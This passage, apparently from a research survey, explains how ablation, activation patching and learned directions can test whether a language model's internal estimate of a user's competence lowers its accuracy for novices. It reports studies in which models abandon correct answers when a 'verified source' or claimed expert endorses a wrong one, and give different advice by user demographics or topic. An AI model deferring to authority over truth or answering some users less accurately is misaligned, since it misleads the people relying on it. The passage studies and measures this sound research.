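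Finally, later layers may compensate for the missing estimate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model completing factual sentences. In the paper's examples, when the researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than usual. The compensation was partial, and it occurred even though the model had not been trained with parts randomly switched off, which might have taught it to compensate. The researchers disabled whole layers, so a change along one direction may not cause the same compensation. If it does, removing the estimate would close less of the gap than the estimate normally causes.

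### Probing again after the removal

The original probe can't tell whether the removal worked. The edit fixes the component that it reads, so it will give every user the same score even if competence remains elsewhere. The researcher needs new probes:

1. Run the model with the edit on, using prompts that played no part in fitting the eraser.
2. Save the activations at every layer from the first edit onwards, at the tokens of the question and at the last token.
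3. Train a new linear probe and a small neural network at each layer, and score both by AUROC within each subject.
4. Train the same probes on shuffled labels as a control.
5. Ask the model to guess the user's education with the edit on.

Elazar and colleagues found that information removed from one layer often reappears in later ones. When they removed part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When they removed it from a higher layer, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. When they hid the word to be predicted, however, early removal did more lasting harm than late removal. Yan, Wu and Le didn't test whether a probe could still recover the user's demographics after their edit.

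New probes for competence will probably succeed after almost any removal, because a probe that detects the word "fourteen" can still sort the prompts. It would be a mistake to keep removing information until every such probe fails, because that would delete the wording along with the estimate, and the gap might then close under either explanation. The earlier test across cues avoids this problem by training probes on biographies and testing them on misspelled questions, or the reverse.

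| Competence readable across different cues after removal? | Accuracy gap after removal | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Closes because novices improve | The estimate probably causes the gap, unless the eraser also removed wording |
| No | Stays the same | The wording probably causes the gap |
| Yes | Closes because novices improve | The removed part matters, and the remaining copy has little effect on answers |
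| Yes | Stays the same | Inconclusive: the model may be using the remaining copy |

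## Patching the estimate between matched prompts

Ablation sets the model's competence estimate for every user to a value the experimenter chooses. Patching instead gives the novice's prompt the value the model computed for an expert asking the same question, or vice versa, so the two prompts determine the size of the edit. The hard part is copying the competence estimate without also copying the other differences between the prompts.

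### One question, four runs

Suppose the question is whether water boils at a higher or a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level. The novice's biography reads "I have no qualifications and I keep bees", and the expert's reads "I have two doctorates and I keep bees". The procedure is:

1. Run the expert prompt and save the residual stream at one middle layer, for every token from the start of the question onwards.
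2. Run the novice prompt and save the same vectors.
3. Run the novice prompt again, replace its vectors at that layer with the expert's, and let the later layers finish the answer.
4. Run the expert prompt again with the novice's vectors.
5. Score all four answers and record the margin of the correct option over the best wrong one.

The difference in accuracy between runs 2 and 3, measured over many questions, is the indirect effect with novice cues (4 points in the invented example). The difference between runs 1 and 4 is the indirect effect with expert cues (3 points). Both interpretations assume that the copied vectors differ only in the competence estimate.

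The margins for one question might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Run | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert prompt | 1.8 | Right |
| Novice prompt | −0.6 | Wrong |
| Novice prompt with expert vectors | 0.9 | Right |
| Expert prompt with novice vectors | 0.2 | Right |

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* puts such results on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

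recovery = (patched margin − novice margin) / (expert margin − novice margin)

Here that is 1.5/2.4, or 63%. Patching the other way removes 1.6 of the same 2.4, or 67%, although the expert's answer stays right.

On most questions the two ordinary margins will be almost equal, so dividing by their difference gives absurd values. It's better to average the numerator and the denominator separately over all questions before dividing. Patching only the questions that the novice prompt gets wrong can make damage to the model look like recovery. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that a patch that merely damages the model makes its answers more equally likely, which raises a negative margin towards zero. A useful control is to patch in vectors from a second novice with a different biography, which should restore very little.

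### Why the two directions can disagree

*How to use and interpret activation patching* defines "denoising" as patching from the prompt that works into the one that fails, and "noising" as the reverse. Denoising tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether they are necessary to maintain it.

Suppose the model stores the competence estimate in two places, and a novice value in either one is enough to lower the answer's accuracy. Patching the expert value into one place in the novice prompt then won't restore accuracy, because the other place still holds the novice value. Patching the novice value into one place in the expert prompt will lower accuracy. If accuracy falls only when both places hold a novice value, the results are reversed, so a single expert value restores accuracy on the novice prompt and a single novice value has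 no effect on the expert prompt.

*PatchLens* interprets an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was somewhere else. That would be a mistake in the two-copy case, because the patched place does hold the estimate and affect the answer. Patching in both directions catches this mistake, and patching several places together catches more.

### What a whole vector carries

A patch transfers every difference between the two prompts that is present in the copied vectors. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model handles language, and patching in activations from a sentence about the Louvre shows where it handles the landmark. Neither patch reveals how the model handles what the two prompts share, such as being a statement about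 a place.

The beekeeper prompts differ in only two words, but those words may also change what the model encodes about the user's age, income or preferred style of answer. Copying whole vectors from Dr. Williams's prompt into Jimmy's would also carry over the difference in dialect, so if this closed the accuracy gap, we couldn't tell whether the competence estimate or the wording had caused it.

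A late patch can copy the answer itself. Near the last layer, the vector at the final token mostly determines the next word, so patching in the expert prompt's vector will make the model answer the novice prompt as it answered the expert one, whatever caused the gap in accuracy. One way to check for this is to take the expert vector from a different question, whose correct option has a different letter. If the model then gives that letter, the patch copied an answer and not just an estimate of the user.

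### Swapping one component

A narrower patch leaves most of the novice's vector alone and replaces only its component along the competence direction v, which has length one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write this kind of patch as

h′ = h(novice) + [v · h(expert) − v · h(novice)] v

Take a residual stream with two entries and v = (0.6, 0.8). The novice's vector is (2, 1) and the expert's is (3, 4). Their positions along v are

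novice: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

expert: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

The patch therefore adds 3v, which is (1.8, 2.4), and produces (3.8, 3.4). Suppose the direction at right angles to v, (0.8, −0.6), encodes dialect:

| Vector | Competence | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Novice (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Expert (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| Whole-vector patch (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| One-component patch (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 1 |

The one-component patch gives the novice prompt the expert prompt's competence value but keeps its own dialect value, which the whole-vector patch overwrites. This works only if v accurately represents competence. If v also partly represents dialect, the patch will transfer some of the expert prompt's dialect value too.

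The formula has the same form as steering with α = 3, except that α now varies from pair to pair. If another biography moves the estimate by only half a unit, the patch does too. When patching several layers, the researcher should recompute v · h(novice) at each layer during the patched run, so that each patch sets the component to the expert's value for that layer. Differences saved from the unpatched runs would add up across layers, as repeated steering pushes do, and overshoot the expert's value.

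### Choosing tokens and layers

Whole phrases rarely match token for token. "No qualifications" and "two doctorates" may split into different numbers of tokens, so the researcher has to check each pair with the model's own tokeniser. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends replacing the key words with similar ones of equal token length. It compares this method with adding random noise to the vectors that enter the first layer, which needs no second prompt, using GPT-2 on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On normal prompts, the heads that copy the right name gave it 58% of their attention. Swapping the names kept this mechanism intact but reversed the names' roles, whereas noise split the attention 26% to 21% between the two names. Restoring a group of earlier heads recovered the whole margin for the right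 name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

If two biographies differ in length, the question's tokens can still be paired, because the question is identical in both prompts. Padding the shorter biography with a neutral phrase also puts those tokens at the same positions.

Those question tokens are usually a better place to patch than the biography. At the first layer, replacing the vectors for "no qualifications" with those for "two doctorates" is equivalent to changing the text of the prompt, so it reproduces the total effect under either explanation. The biography's vectors at later layers contain more of what the model has inferred, but they probably still encode the words. The question's words are the same for both users, so any difference between its vectors must have come from the biography through attention. Patching only the last token would miss whatever the question's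 other tokens contribute to later layers.

In a longer answer, the model's replies to the expert and novice prompts soon diverge, so the researcher can no longer match them token by token. For the tokens the model generates, the researcher could hold the component along v at its value at the expert prompt's last token. Multiple-choice answers avoid this mismatch.

The layer also has to be chosen on separate questions, preferably by testing one layer at a time, as Yan, Wu and Le did. Patching neighbouring layers together can make a weak effect look concentrated. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared joint and single patching of adjacent MLP layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately) in GPT-2 XL, using factual sentences. Patching 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from summing the layers'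 separate effects. Joint patching measures the effect of the whole group, so it can't identify one layer as the place where the model uses the estimate.

### Routes round the patch

As with ablation, later layers can attend to the biography again and rebuild the novice estimate after the patch. Patching the question tokens as well as the last token doesn't prevent this, since the question tokens can also attend to the biography.

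Repeating the one-component patch at every later layer overwrites the estimate each time the model rebuilds it along v. The researcher could instead stop later heads from attending to the biography, but this also blocks the wording's direct effect, so they would need to compare the result with a run that blocks the same attention without the patch.

*Path patching* lets a changed activation affect only one chosen later component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes two circuits that path patching can tell apart but ordinary patching can't. In the first, A affects C only through B, which is pure mediation. In the second, A affects C directly, and B, which also depends on A, strengthens or weakens that effect. If A is the biography, B the competence estimate and C the answer, patching only the estimate could change accuracy in both circuits. A researcher who finds an effect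 therefore still has to test the direct connection from biography to answer.

### Patching who made a claim

The closest experiment on current models varies who endorses an answer instead of who asks the question. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave models trivia questions with two options and a note endorsing the wrong one. When the note cited a "verified source", seven of eight models abandoned 45% to 88% of the answers they otherwise got right. Most of the models were less swayed when the endorsement came from a user who claimed to be an expert.

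Kumar and Chopra first computed a source direction and a user direction, each from the difference between prompts with and without an endorsement. The two directions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.914 in Qwen3.5-27B (1 means identical). Yet removing the source direction from this model lowered its agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 points and with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user direction lowered agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and with wrong users by 41.6. They tentatively suggest that both directions mostly encode the presence of an endorsement and differ only in a small part that encodes who made it.

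They then built a patch from that small part. Using 800 fitting items, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the cue for source, user and neutral prompts. If s is the source average minus the neutral one, and u the user average minus the neutral one, then

m = (s + u)/2

d = (s − u) − the projection of (s − u) onto m

For instance, let s = (6, 2) and u = (4, −2), where the first number measures how strongly the model represents an endorsement. Then m = (5, 0) and s − u = (2, 4). Removing the part along m leaves d = (0, 4), so a patch along d no longer changes the first number.

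At one layer, they added a multiple of this direction at every token of the cue, positive or negative depending on which way they wanted to shift the model. The text, the options and the endorsed answer stayed the same. They fixed the layer and the size of the patch before testing on 512 new items, in three models and three wordings. For example, the "reported speech" wording introduces the claim with either "The speaker is a verified expert source" or "The speaker is the user". The table gives deference to the wrong answer in percentage points, computed from the margin between the wrong and correct answers.

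| Model and wording | Gap between source and user | Source shifted towards user | User shifted towards source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, direct | 34.8 | −19.1 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3.5, reported speech | 20.1 | −11.0 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3.5, structured fields | 15.6 | −8.6 | +9.4 |
| GPT-OSS, direct | 86.5 | −52.4 | +55.1 |
| GPT-OSS, reported speech | 50.0 | −30.5 | +32.0 |
| GPT-OSS, structured fields | 38.9 | −23.3 | +24.6 |
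| OLMo-3.1, direct | 58.8 | −33.4 | +34.9 |
| OLMo-3.1, reported speech | 34.0 | −19.4 | +20.3 |
| OLMo-3.1, structured fields | 26.5 | −14.7 | +15.4 |

Shifting source prompts towards the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap in each of the nine combinations. The opposite shift had an effect of nearly the same size, so there is little sign that the patched signal interacts with the rest of the prompt. Moving the note from after the options to before the question changed the share of the gap closed by at most one percentage point.

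The effect also appeared in Qwen3.5's generated answers. In the reported-speech condition, deference fell by 10.6 points, close to the 11.0 estimated from margins. Kumar and Chopra report this comparison only for Qwen3.5.

At five neighbouring layers of OLMo-3.1, the shifts towards the user were −7.0, −14.0, −19.4, −14.0 and −7.0. These values are symmetrical to a tenth of a point, which is odd because real effects that peak at one layer seldom fall off so evenly on both sides. An independent rerun would be useful.

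The patch is also less specific than its name suggests. Each prompt receives the same vector, whatever its partner's value. This is closer to steering by a natural amount than to the swap described above. The edited tokens are also the words that differ between the prompts. All three source wordings contain the phrase "verified expert source", and in Qwen3.5 the patch was applied at layer 5 of 64, where the vectors may still mostly encode individual words. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that their contrast doesn't prove the patch changes only the speaker's identity.

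### Adapting the design to user competence

| Part of the design | Kumar and Chopra | Test of the accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A source or a user endorses an answer | An expert or a novice asks the question |
| Neutral prompt | No endorsement | A biography of similar length that says nothing about competence |
| Suggested answer | The same wrong answer in both | None |
| Edit | The same vector for every item | Each prompt gets its partner's value |
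| Tokens | The cue | The question and the answer |
| Outcome | Deference to the wrong answer | Accuracy and the margin of the correct option |

The prompts must leave out the user's suggested answer, because including it would make this a test of deference. In the Llama 2 steering experiment, steering the model towards "educated" made it accept more wrong answers from users, so patching between novice and expert could easily have opposite effects on deference and on accuracy when the user suggests no answer.

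Removing the shared component m could also delete the whole competence signal. Suppose the model already treats a user with a neutral biography as an expert. The expert biography then changes nothing, so s = 0 and m = u/2. The difference s − u is −u, which lies entirely along m, so subtracting its projection onto m leaves d = 0. With matched biographies, the simple difference between expert and novice avoids this problem.

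The sample would also have to be much larger. In the authority study, 512 items are enough to study even the smallest gap, 15.6 points. The earlier calculation gave about 2,090 questions for an accuracy gap of 3 points if the estimate explains half of it, or 1.5 points. Random controls would have to be stricter too. In Qwen3.5, patches on random or shuffled sets of tokens changed deference by up to half a point, which is negligible next to 11 points but is a third of a 1.5-point effect. Those controls change where the patch is applied, so a test of competence would also need controls that change the patch's direction.

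### Learning the direction by patching

A researcher can also search for the direction that gives the best patches, instead of taking it from a probe or from group averages. *Distributed alignment search*, a method from Geiger and colleagues, does this by gradient descent. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes it as learning a rotation of the activation space after which a few coordinates represent the variable of interest. Training adjusts the rotation to maximise *interchange intervention accuracy*, which measures how well the outputs after a swap match what the hypothesis predicts.

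For competence, the obvious prediction is that patching in the value from an expert's prompt will correct a wrong answer given to a novice. Training on this prediction would be circular, as would choosing a probe by its effect on accuracy, so the model's guess about the user's education is again a safer target.

Even then, the search may overfit to the training examples. Makelov and colleagues applied it to the task with John and Mary and found that overfitting was a concern when the training set contained only a few names, so they tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. In a test of competence, the biographies take the place of the names. A direction learned from ten biographies might detect the words "Harvard" and "farm" rather than the model's estimate of competence. Only a test with new biographies would reveal this.

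*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that the search's accuracy measure also assumes separate activations for separate variables, which real networks may not have. If competence and nationality share activations, no rotation will give each its own coordinates. The basic method leaves the researcher to choose the number of coordinates, but *Interpretability at Scale* proposes learning that number too.

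### Patches that open an unused route

A one-component patch can produce exactly the expected answer without touching the variable that the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that takes one number x, stores it as (x, 0, x) and computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output is always x, and only the third number carries it there. The first number is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, because it would affect the output but never varies. Let x be 2 for a novice and 5 for an expert, and patch the novice along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

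| Run | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Expert | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Novice patched along v | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |

Patching takes the difference between the disconnected number's values on the expert and novice prompts and adds half of it to the dormant number. The output then matches the expert prompt's output, even though the third number keeps its value from the novice prompt.

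In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction of this kind in an MLP layer that earlier research had found contributes little to the task with John and Mary. Patching along it reduced the model's margin for the right name by 46.7%. The effect fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. Patching the layer's entire activation slightly raised the margin instead. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch of this kind is little evidence of what the layer learned in training.

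Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that passed these checks, in the residual stream at the last token. Patching along it reduced the margin by 140.7%, so on average the model favored the other name. The reduction was 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore, and 123.6% when the whole vector was patched. They recommend the residual stream for such searches because every update at a token position passes through it.

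The result also depends on how the researcher finds the direction. A direction learned from the model's outputs may include a number that is the same for both groups, but a difference in means can't, because that number cancels out. In the tiny network, the difference in means gives the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2, and patching along it correctly changes the third number from 2 to 5. For competence, the researcher can compare the one-component patch with a whole-vector patch at the same place. If only the one-component patch closes the accuracy gap, an unused route is a likely reason, although other differences in the whole vector might also be cancelling the benefit.

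In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches, though they also say the examples advanced the field.

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of the point. Rotating the axes of the tiny network makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal, and the other two become the disconnected and dormant directions. They also could not rule out that the MLP layer in GPT-2 really has two components whose effects normally cancel. The patch would then change one component and expose its effect. They consider this unlikely, because near-perfect cancellation would have to be common.

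Researchers can judge a patch by whether it explains the accuracy gap, without settling what counts as an illusion. A route that is inactive for both novices and experts, or whose parts always cancel out, contributes nothing to the gap in ordinary use. A patch that restores accuracy through such a route therefore doesn't explain the gap, even if it does so reliably. Researchers need to show that the patched component already differs between unpatched novice and expert prompts, and that the part of it that later layers can use accounts for the change in accuracy.

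## Ruling out other variables that travel with competence

Removing a direction can close the accuracy gap even if the direction represents something other than the user's competence. People with little schooling also tend to earn less and may ask about different subjects, so a direction built from novice and expert prompts could encode income or subject matter instead. The table lists the main alternative explanations. "Score" means a prompt's position along the supposed competence direction.

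| Rival variable | Prompts that separate it from competence | Result if the direction carries the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Income, age or nationality | A rich user who left school at fourteen, and a poor one with a doctorate | The score follows income, not schooling |
| English fluency | A professor who writes weak English, and a native speaker who left school at fourteen | The professor gets the lower score |
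| Conversation topic | The same user asks about tractors, then about telescopes | The score changes with the topic |
| Quality of the text so far | A careless passage that the user wrote, or that the user quotes from someone else | The score is low both times |
| How simple the answer should be | "I am a professor of physics. Explain it as simply as you can." | The score falls to a novice's level |
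| Trust in the user's claims | The same question with and without the user's own suggested answer | Removing the direction changes accuracy only when the user suggests an answer |
| Whether to refuse | Questions on harmless and on sensitive subjects | Removing the direction turns refusals into answers but corrects no wrong ones |

Fluency is part of competence in the broad sense used here, but a researcher who claims to have found an estimate of education has to separate education from fluency. The attribution-swapped prompts separate competence from text quality.

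Trust in the user is harder to separate from competence. In the Llama 2 challenge experiment, steering the model along an education direction changed how readily it accepted users' corrections, whereas Wang and colleagues found that claimed expertise hardly affected agreement with wrong answers. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that Wang and colleagues mostly described users by level of skill, such as being "able to work independently on common tasks". It used recognised roles, from first-year medical student to board-certified physician, and argues that models defer to social standing rather than skill. The objection is only partly right, since Wang and colleagues' most expert users included professors, but it suggests a useful comparison between a self-taught user who knows the subject well and a senior official who doesn't. *Claim Framing as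 a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* has templates for a similar comparison between users who are experts in a related field, in an unrelated one or in neither.

### Topic in real conversations

Biographies and synthetic conversations contain strong cues to competence. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. It took 8,011 from PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. Another 26,521 came from the Community Alignment Dataset, which covers 1,220 people in India and the United States. The participants reported their education, age, gender and other attributes.

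After each conversation, the researchers added a high-stakes question, such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor about several days of poor sleep. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered 50 questions in each of five areas: government benefits, medicine, law, politics and salaries.

Many differences between groups were statistically significant but small. On the yes-or-no questions, the two most distinct groups differed by at most 4.86 percentage points, or about two questions in 50. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Education was among the attributes that mattered least. Individual conversations differed far more, by up to 50 percentage points on the yes-or-no questions and $20,000 in recommended salary.

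Neplenbroek and colleagues then had Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, guess the PRISM users' attributes from their conversations. They scored the guesses with micro-averaged F1, which equals the percentage of correct guesses when the model makes one guess per user.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Random guessing | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education (low, middle, high) | 33.0 | 33.3 | 59.7 |
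| English proficiency (native or not) | 70.4 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 33.3 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 33.3 | 52.8 |

Kimi guessed education no better than chance, but it could often distinguish native from non-native speakers. If a model like this answered less educated users less accurately in real conversations, its estimate of their fluency would be a more likely cause than its estimate of their education.

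Linear probes on Gemma and Llama were also weak. Their best F1 scores were around 40 when distinguishing all the groups for an attribute, and around 70 for two groups of equal size. English proficiency was again the easiest to predict. Gemma's probe for all the education levels in PRISM never beat both baselines, whereas Chen and colleagues' probes recovered education from synthetic conversations with 96% accuracy. The models differ, but the gap adds to the suspicion that synthetic conversations contain clearer signs of a user's education than real ones do.

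A model may have a competence estimate even if probes perform poorly. These probes were linear and read only the last token, which may encode the assistant's reply more than the user, since the conversations usually end with that reply. More importantly, the labels were the users' true attributes, and a model's estimate can be wrong. If a model encodes a graduate with careless spelling as a novice, a probe that detects this estimate will be scored as wrong against the graduate's true education, but the estimate could still make the answer worse.

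### What the regressions can't separate

Neplenbroek and colleagues fitted regressions to find out what predicted the answers. The predictors were the users' attributes, the conversation topic, and features of the text such as emotion, politeness and readability. In their main regressions, a topic had the largest coefficient in 27 of 30 combinations of model, dataset and subject area. The three exceptions were all Qwen on PRISM. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches.

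They also compared pairs of PRISM users directly. The table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users in each pair.

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added $173 to $194 to the difference, while changing the group added only $4 to $25.

In PRISM, conversation topics varied with education. People whose highest completed education was secondary school talked more often about animals and pets, and more educated people talked more often about travel. A probe for education trained on these conversations could therefore learn to detect talk about pets instead. Weeber and colleagues' chat histories also came from PRISM, so they have the same problem. The researchers balanced the other attributes when comparing groups but did not control for topic.

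The regressions also can't show whether topic affects the answer directly or through the model's estimate of the user. A conversation about budget travel might lead the model to encode its user as poor, whoever wrote it, and then to recommend a lower salary. The regression would count this as an effect of topic, because its variables include the user's actual attributes but not the model's estimate of them. Random assignment of topics doesn't solve this, because an assigned topic could still change what the model encodes. Most participants in the Community Alignment Dataset, for example, received a ready-made opening prompt, so their topics revealed little about them but could still have changed the model's estimate.

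Telling the models to avoid bias based on user characteristics cut the number of significant group differences from 16 to 9 for political questions, but only from 15 to 14 for benefits, and the number for salaries stayed at 18. This would make sense if topic affects the answers directly, without any estimate of the user, but the models may also have failed to follow the instruction.

All these results concern advice, which Neplenbroek and colleagues didn't score for correctness. A conversation about luxury might reasonably change a salary recommendation, but it shouldn't change an answer about the boiling point of water. Adding SciQ questions to the same conversations would test whether their topic also affects accuracy.

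### Recognising a group without stereotyping it

A model could recognise that a user has little schooling without answering less accurately. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether recognition could be similarly separated from stereotyping for race and gender in Gemma-2-9B. They measured recognition by having the model label people's names by race or gender, and stereotyping by having it label professions in the same way.

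Shan and Mueller used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In each layer, they set 100 features to zero, choosing them either by *attribution* (their estimated effect on the model's answer) or by *correlation* with the group label. Bias here is how far the profession labels are from an equal split between races, so zero means no bias.

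| Race features removed | Names labelled correctly | Bias for professions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| From names, by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| From names, by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| From professions, by correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |

The attribution features in the second row contributed much more to stereotyping than to recognition. Removing the features in the last row lowered recognition by 14 points without reducing bias. But this separation between stereotyping and recognition depended on the format of the task. When the model had to write the label before the name or profession instead of after it, removing race features lowered recognition and increased bias.

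To measure bias about education, Shan and Mueller had the model choose the level of education that each profession requires and compared its choices with US labour statistics. Removing attribution features increased the bias by 75.5%, because the model began to choose a bachelor's degree for almost every profession. Removing correlation features reduced the bias by 30.7%. They didn't test whether the model could still recognise an individual's education, so these results don't show that recognising low education can be separated from a bias against it.

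Shan and Mueller also looked at what activated the most influential features for race and gender. They interpret these features as markers of formal, technical and academic language, which the model uses as a proxy for competence. That interpretation is loose, since the features they list respond to things like dates, numbers and programming syntax. Still, a direction that separates experts from novices could easily represent the formality of the text rather than the model's estimate of the writer's competence.

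### A direction for every rival

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) offers a good template for separating related variables. It covers three behaviours, which are agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) but almost perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). Steering towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 points across layers, and the more affected of the other two behaviours by 1.0 point. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

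Adapted to competence, the method has five steps:

1. Build a direction for each rival from prompts in which the rival varies and competence doesn't. For simplicity, the prompts could share a biography but end in either "Answer simply" or "Answer in full technical detail".
2. Report the cosine similarity between the competence direction and each rival at every layer. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions it is typically about 1/√4096 = 0.016 in size, so 0.2 is already a substantial overlap.
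3. Remove each rival alone and check that its own outcome changes. Removing simplicity, for example, should make answers to novices and experts equally hard to read. If it doesn't, the direction is a poor measure of simplicity, and a lack of effect on accuracy rules nothing out.
4. Remove competence alone, then all the rivals together, then everything together.
5. After each removal, measure accuracy, reading level, refusals and agreement with users' claims.

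Removing both directions together shows whether each contributes separately. Suppose removing the competence direction closes 4 points of a 6-point accuracy gap and removing the fluency direction closes 2. If removing both closes all 6, each direction probably makes a separate contribution. If removing both closes only 4, the competence direction probably already contains the part of fluency that affects accuracy.

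The researcher can also remove the rival variables' directions from the competence direction and then steer along what remains. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this for their three behaviours, and steering along each direction still mainly changed the intended behaviour. They point out that earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole because a difference in means computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each component of sycophancy. A direction computed from Jimmy's and Dr. Williams's biographies would likewise mix all the differences between them.

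### The double-dissociation test

In a *double dissociation*, one intervention changes the first of two outcomes but not the second, and another intervention changes the second but not the first. Cognitive neuroscientists treat this as evidence that two functions are at least partly separate. Finding only one of these effects is weaker evidence, because one outcome may be easier to disturb than the other.

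In this invented example, the reading grade is the school year a reader needs to have reached to follow the answer.

| Direction removed | Accuracy, novice cues | Accuracy, expert cues | Reading grade, novice cues | Reading grade, expert cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 80% | 7 | 11 |
| "Competence" | 79% | 80% | 7 | 11 |
| "Simplicity" | 74% | 80% | 11 | 11 |
| Both | 79% | 80% | 11 | 11 |
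| Random | 74% | 80% | 7 | 11 |

Removing "competence" restores 5 of the 6 points of accuracy lost for novices, but the answers they get are still written at a seventh-grade level. Removing "simplicity" raises the writing to an eleventh-grade level without improving accuracy. Simpler writing therefore doesn't explain the lower accuracy for novices here.

Experiments rarely separate two effects completely. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changing the length of activation vectors with changing their angle. Changing the length lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for changing the angle, but changing the angle did much more harm to general text prediction. Larger changes of either kind harmed both outcomes, so the paper claims only a partial separation.

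Removing part of a model can also produce misleading differences by damaging the model generally. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) suggests comparing removals that harm overall language modelling equally.

The estimate explanation doesn't require a double dissociation. If the model uses one estimate both to choose simpler words and to produce worse answers, removing it will change both outcomes. Other patterns are therefore informative too:

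| Removing "competence" closes | Removing "simplicity" closes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The accuracy gap | The reading gap | The two variables act separately |
| Both gaps | The reading gap | The estimate affects accuracy and simplicity by different routes |
| Both gaps | Both gaps | The estimate lowers accuracy by making answers simpler, or both directions carry the same variable |
| Neither gap | Both gaps | The cues make answers simpler without the estimate, and simplicity lowers accuracy |

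In the third row, a cosine similarity near 1 would suggest that the two directions carry the same variable.

### Why perpendicular directions are not enough

Subtracting from one direction its overlap with the other has some benefits. It makes the two directions perpendicular (orthogonal), and *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains that a component along one of two perpendicular directions doesn't affect a linear reading of the other. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) also found, in a small numerical example, that interventions were more accurate when features overlapped less.

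But subtraction can't separate two concepts that the model stores as one. Suppose the model has a single number for how much the user can understand, and uses it both to choose simple words and to answer the question. A researcher estimates two directions from different sets of prompts:

competence: c = (1, 0.1)

simplicity: s = (1, −0.1)

The first entry is the shared number, and the second reflects accidental differences in wording between the two sets. Subtracting from s its projection onto c gives

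s′ = s − (0.99/1.01)c ≈ (0.02, −0.20)

The vector s′ is perpendicular to c but consists almost entirely of the accidental differences. Removing s′ would hardly change how simple the answers are, while removing c would change both their simplicity and their accuracy. The researcher might then conclude that only competence matters. Subtracting in the other order would count the shared number as part of "simplicity" and lead to the opposite conclusion.

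Even when the model stores two concepts separately, along perpendicular directions, the scores along those directions can be statistically dependent. For example, if less educated users in the data are also less fluent, the education and fluency scores will rise and fall together. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves the general point, and *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) says that activations outside a concept's own directions probably always contain some information about it.

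The angle also depends on the choice of scale. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling the first entry of each gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not, since their dot product is 3. If the model's later weights halve that entry, its behavior stays the same. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) therefore links concepts that can change independently to nearly perpendicular directions only when angles are measured in a suitable way.

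Later layers can also mix the directions again. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one of two perpendicular directions could change how strongly later activations expressed the other. When Yan, Wu and Le removed a direction, they often affected a second attribute too, even though they had subtracted the overlap between the directions.

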